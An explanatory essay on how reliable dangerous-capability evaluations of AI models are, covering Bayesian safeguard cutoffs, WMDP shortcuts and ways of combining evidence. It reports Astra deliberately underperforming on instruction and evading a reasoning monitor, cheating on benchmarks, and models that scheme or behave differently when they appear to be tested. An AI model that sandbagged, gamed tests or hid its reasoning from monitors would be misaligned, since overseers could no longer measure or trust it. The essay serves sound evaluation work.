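How much a test result should change an evaluator's mind depends on how often models with and without the capability pass. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new models have a dangerous capability, and that on a fairly good test, 90% of the capable models pass and 10% of the incapable ones do. Then 18 capable and 8 incapable models pass, so a pass raises the chance that a model is capable from 20% to 69% (18 ÷ 26). Of the 74 that fail, 2 are capable, so a failure lowers the chance to 2.7%.

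In general, if π is the chance before the test, *a* the pass rate of capable models and *b* that of incapable ones, Bayes' rule gives:

chance after a pass = π*a* / [π*a* + (1 − π)*b*]

chance after a failure = π(1 − *a*) / [π(1 − *a*) + (1 − π)(1 − *b*)]

Now suppose shortcuts let half of the incapable models pass. Or suppose there are no shortcuts, but a short time limit or a strict scoring program makes half of the capable models fail.

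| Test | Capable models that pass | Incapable models that pass | Chance of the capability after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good | 90% | 10% | 69% | 2.7% |
| With shortcuts | 90% | 50% | 31% | 4.8% |
| With construct-irrelevant difficulty | 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% |

Shortcuts mainly weaken the evidence from a pass, while construct-irrelevant difficulty mainly weakens the evidence from a failure.

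### How likely a capability must be to justify safeguards

Let *p* be the chance that the model has the capability. Adding safeguards is a mistake if the model lacks it, and that mistake costs L_over. Leaving them out is a mistake if the model has the capability, and costs L_under. The average loss from adding safeguards is therefore (1 − *p*) × L_over, and the average loss from leaving them out is *p* × L_under. Adding them is better when:

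*p* × L_under > (1 − *p*) × L_over

Rearranging gives the cutoff:

*p* > L_over / (L_over + L_under)

If missing a capability is ten times as bad as adding needless safeguards, the developer should add safeguards when the chance that the model has the capability is above 1/11, or about 9%. On the fairly good test, the developer should add them after a pass (69%) and can leave them out after a failure (2.7%). Shortcuts change these chances to 31% and 4.8%, but neither decision changes. With construct-irrelevant difficulty, the developer should add safeguards even after a failure, because the chance is then 12%.

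The difference arises because the starting chance of 20% is already above the cutoff. Without a test, the developer should add safeguards, so the test is useful only if a failure can justify leaving them out. Shortcuts can't make a pass reassuring, because even if every incapable model passed, a pass would still leave an 18% chance of the capability. But once fewer than 64% of capable models pass, a failure no longer justifies leaving out the safeguards.

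A developer that doesn't know about a test's flaws will follow its results. The next table shows the outcomes for 100 models, counting each set of needless safeguards as a loss of 1 and each missed capability as a loss of 10.

| What the developer does | Missed capabilities | Needless safeguards | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the fairly good test | 2 | 8 | 28 |
| Follows the test with shortcuts | 2 | 40 | 60 |
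| Follows the test with construct-irrelevant difficulty | 10 | 8 | 108 |
| Always adds safeguards | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Never adds safeguards | 20 | 0 | 200 |

The test with shortcuts is still better than no test, because always adding safeguards would result in a loss of 80, but the test with construct-irrelevant difficulty is worse than no test.

These conclusions depend on the ratio of the losses. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the cutoff is 50%, and shortcuts reverse the decision after a pass while construct-irrelevant difficulty changes nothing. If a miss is more than 36 times as harmful as the other mistake, even the fairly good test can't justify leaving safeguards out. The cutoff also depends on how effective the safeguards are. If a miss is ten times as harmful but safeguards would prevent only half of that harm, L_under falls to five times L_over and the cutoff rises to 17%.

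Companies rarely give enough information for anyone to calculate a cutoff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies on how well they define the risk they are willing to accept, and all of them got less than 25%. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation of its own framework, but this vague wording makes it unclear what would count as a violation.

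Precautionary classification relies on a low cutoff. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By September 1, it had enough evidence to conclude that Astra had the capability. If it had waited for that evidence, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model without the extra controls.

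### The argument that inflated scores err towards caution

Shortcuts make models look more dangerous than they are. The example supports treating this overestimate as a safety margin for a single decision in which missing a dangerous capability does much more harm than needless safeguards, because shortcuts did not increase the number of missed capabilities. The argument is weaker when we also consider the harm restrictions do and the other uses of test scores.

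In the example, shortcuts raise the number of needless safeguards from 8 to 40. Safeguards can seriously burden legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% because too many were false alarms. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Neither case shows that an inflated score led to needless safeguards, but both show how such safeguards would burden users. In cybersecurity, needless safeguards can also create a safety risk, because defenders who can't use a model may leave flaws unrepaired.

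False alarms also make warnings less credible. In the example, shortcuts raise the share of passes that are false alarms from 31% to 69%. A developer that got used to dismissing passes might stop adding safeguards, which would raise the total loss to 200.

Developers already discount some high scores. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated targets instead of people. That judgment may well be right, but it means a high score on this test no longer triggers a response by itself.

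Inflated scores can also make a good safeguard look weak. The filter on biology training data described earlier appears much less effective on multiple-choice WMDP questions than when a program scores each answer separately. A developer who saw only the multiple-choice result might reject the filter and release a more dangerous model.

An over-estimate of one model can cause an under-estimate of another. Because Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test, Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the AI research threshold. That comparison is sound if shortcuts help both models equally. But if Mythos 5 had owed its lead to shortcuts, Sonnet 5 could have been the more capable model.

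Deliberately inflating scores can make trends harder to read. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some tests, so its scores jumped when refusals were counted as successes. OpenAI attributes most of the jump to safety training rather than new ability. Shortcuts can also hide progress, as described earlier, and an evaluator who used the resulting trend to predict the next model's ability would underestimate it.

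Correcting for shortcuts does more harm than good if it causes the test to miss too many capable models. Suppose an evaluator rejects every suspicious pass on the test with shortcuts. This cuts the pass rate of incapable models from 50% to 10%, but it also cuts that of capable models from 90% to 50%, because some of them looked up a solution they didn't need. The results are then the same as for the test with construct-irrelevant difficulty, and the total loss rises from 60 to 108.

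### Does a low WMDP score show that a model lacks the knowledge?

The WMDP paper states that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. Clues in the answer options barely weaken this claim. In the example, shortcuts raised the probability that a model that failed the test still had the capability from 2.7% to only 4.8%, even assuming that capable models gained nothing from them. If shortcuts turned the same share of failures into passes among capable and incapable models, this probability would stay at 2.7%, because both failure rates would shrink by the same factor.

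Clues affect which scores count as low. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology part, so a score near that is no evidence of knowledge, and even 60% is ambiguous.

Scores that understate a model's knowledge are the greater threat to the claim. Refusals, unfamiliar formats and safeguards that suppress knowledge without removing it can all lower a score. A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI tested this on 400 WMDP questions by telling GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%.

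OpenAI then checked whether a monitor that read the models' written reasoning could detect the deception. When researchers also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong on purpose, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none from either model. The company concluded that if Astra tried to under-perform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

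Astra did this only on instruction, so the experiment shows that it can hide knowledge but doesn't show that it tends to. Nobody would mistake 68.9% for ignorance, either. But the experiment does mean that when a monitor finds nothing suspicious, that is only weak evidence that a low score reflects what the model knows.

The WMDP claim is therefore reasonable for a model that answers willingly, can handle the format and shows no sign of recovering the knowledge after a little further training. Even then, the claim covers only what the model can recall, not what it could do with a document an attacker supplies.

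### Combining evidence with different weaknesses

A second test can make up for the first test's weaknesses if it doesn't share them. Suppose half of capable models and 10% of incapable ones pass each of two tests, and a model fails both. If the results are independent, the second failure lowers the chance that the model has the capability from about 12% to 7%, which is below the 9% cutoff. If capable models fail both tests for the same reason, such as refusals, the chance stays near 12%.

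Passes work the same way. Suppose an incapable model has a 50% chance of finding a shortcut in each of two tests. If a model passes both, the chance that it has the capability rises to 45%. But if the same writing habit gives away the answers in both tests, the chance stays near 31%.

OpenAI's case for rating Astra as Critical in cybersecurity drew on different kinds of evidence, which had different weaknesses. The company distrusted Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, for example, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control of the target. OpenAI therefore also tested the model on newer flaws and on real software.

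In the tests on real software, experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Published solutions can't explain these results, because the flaws were previously unknown.

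The security company Irregular, however, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those failures don't disprove the successes in OpenAI's own tests, since one successful attack shows that such an attack is possible, but they do matter for estimating how often Astra would succeed. One of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, and two targets are weak evidence for that. The evidence is stronger for the other condition, which requires a novel attack on a hardened target given a general goal.

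Anthropic could not use automated tests to rule out CB-2 because Mythos 5.1 did well on them. The company relied mainly on experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. The median rating in biology was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. In chemistry, two experts thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. No expert gave it a 4, the rating for insights that only a few people in the world could provide. The experts also found that the model rarely produced new ideas and failed to account for how errors build up over a long project.

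An exercise on crop disease was less reassuring. Biologists working with AI specialists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered fungus. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, so the model seems to have substituted for much of the specialists' knowledge on that task.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises the evidence. It points out that fewer than ten experts may have taken part and that no outside organisation checked the conclusion. It also estimates that human participants in an RNA design test had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic notes that the experts used an earlier version without safeguards, whose weaknesses may have been more pronounced. The resource gap and the use of an earlier version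 both tend to understate the model's ability, so agreement between the RNA test and the experts would be less reassuring than it seems.

METR's own test gave an estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability that depended heavily on how METR scored cheating, so METR had to rely instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

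Undetected cheating on the other benchmarks would probably not overturn that conclusion, because it would have made the model look more capable than it was. Errors that lower scores could more easily overturn it. The scores also came from the company whose model METR was judging, so the evidence was not fully independent.

### Restricting a claim to what the test supports

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that evaluators state exactly which conclusions a result can support. Their procedure, TRACE, addresses models that behave differently when a situation looks like a test. The evaluator writes down the original claim, runs the same tasks in test-like and realistic settings, and measures the difference. The output is a restricted claim, printed next to the original with the reason for the change. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish claims by how well they survive such a difference:

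- A claim that a model can do something survives, at least for the conditions of the test. Astra's attack on the browser shows that it can build such an attack.
- A claim about how often a model will do something becomes weaker. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench doesn't mean that it can exploit every new browser flaw.
- A claim that a model stays below a limit can turn out to be false. This is the kind of claim that developers make when they rule a capability out.

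They illustrate the last case with a model that schemes against its developer in 5% of tests, when the limit is 10%. If other evidence suggests that the rate is 20 percentage points higher in ordinary use, the true rate is 25%, well over the limit.

The same arithmetic applies to hidden knowledge. If a developer had set a limit of 75% on WMDP and tested Astra while the model was under-performing, its score of 68.9% would have been under the limit, although it could score 84.8%. Repeating the test would not have revealed the problem, because every run would have had the same bias. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove more generally that an average score can't show whether a model behaves differently in different settings.

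TRACE works only if the evaluator can create a realistic version of the task. Some tasks, such as multiple-choice virology questions, exist only as tests. For those, Vishwarupe and colleagues would treat the claim as undetermined and have the evaluator specify what evidence could settle it. Publishing the procedure could also help developers train models that behave consistently in the settings evaluators check but not elsewhere.

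Evaluators can apply the same discipline to shortcuts. A developer whose model scores 60% on WMDP biology could report that the model saw the answer options, that always choosing the longest option would score 46%, and that the result doesn't show how much the model knows. That claim is too weak to rule the capability in or out, so a developer who needed to decide would have to run an open-ended test or apply the safeguards as a precaution.
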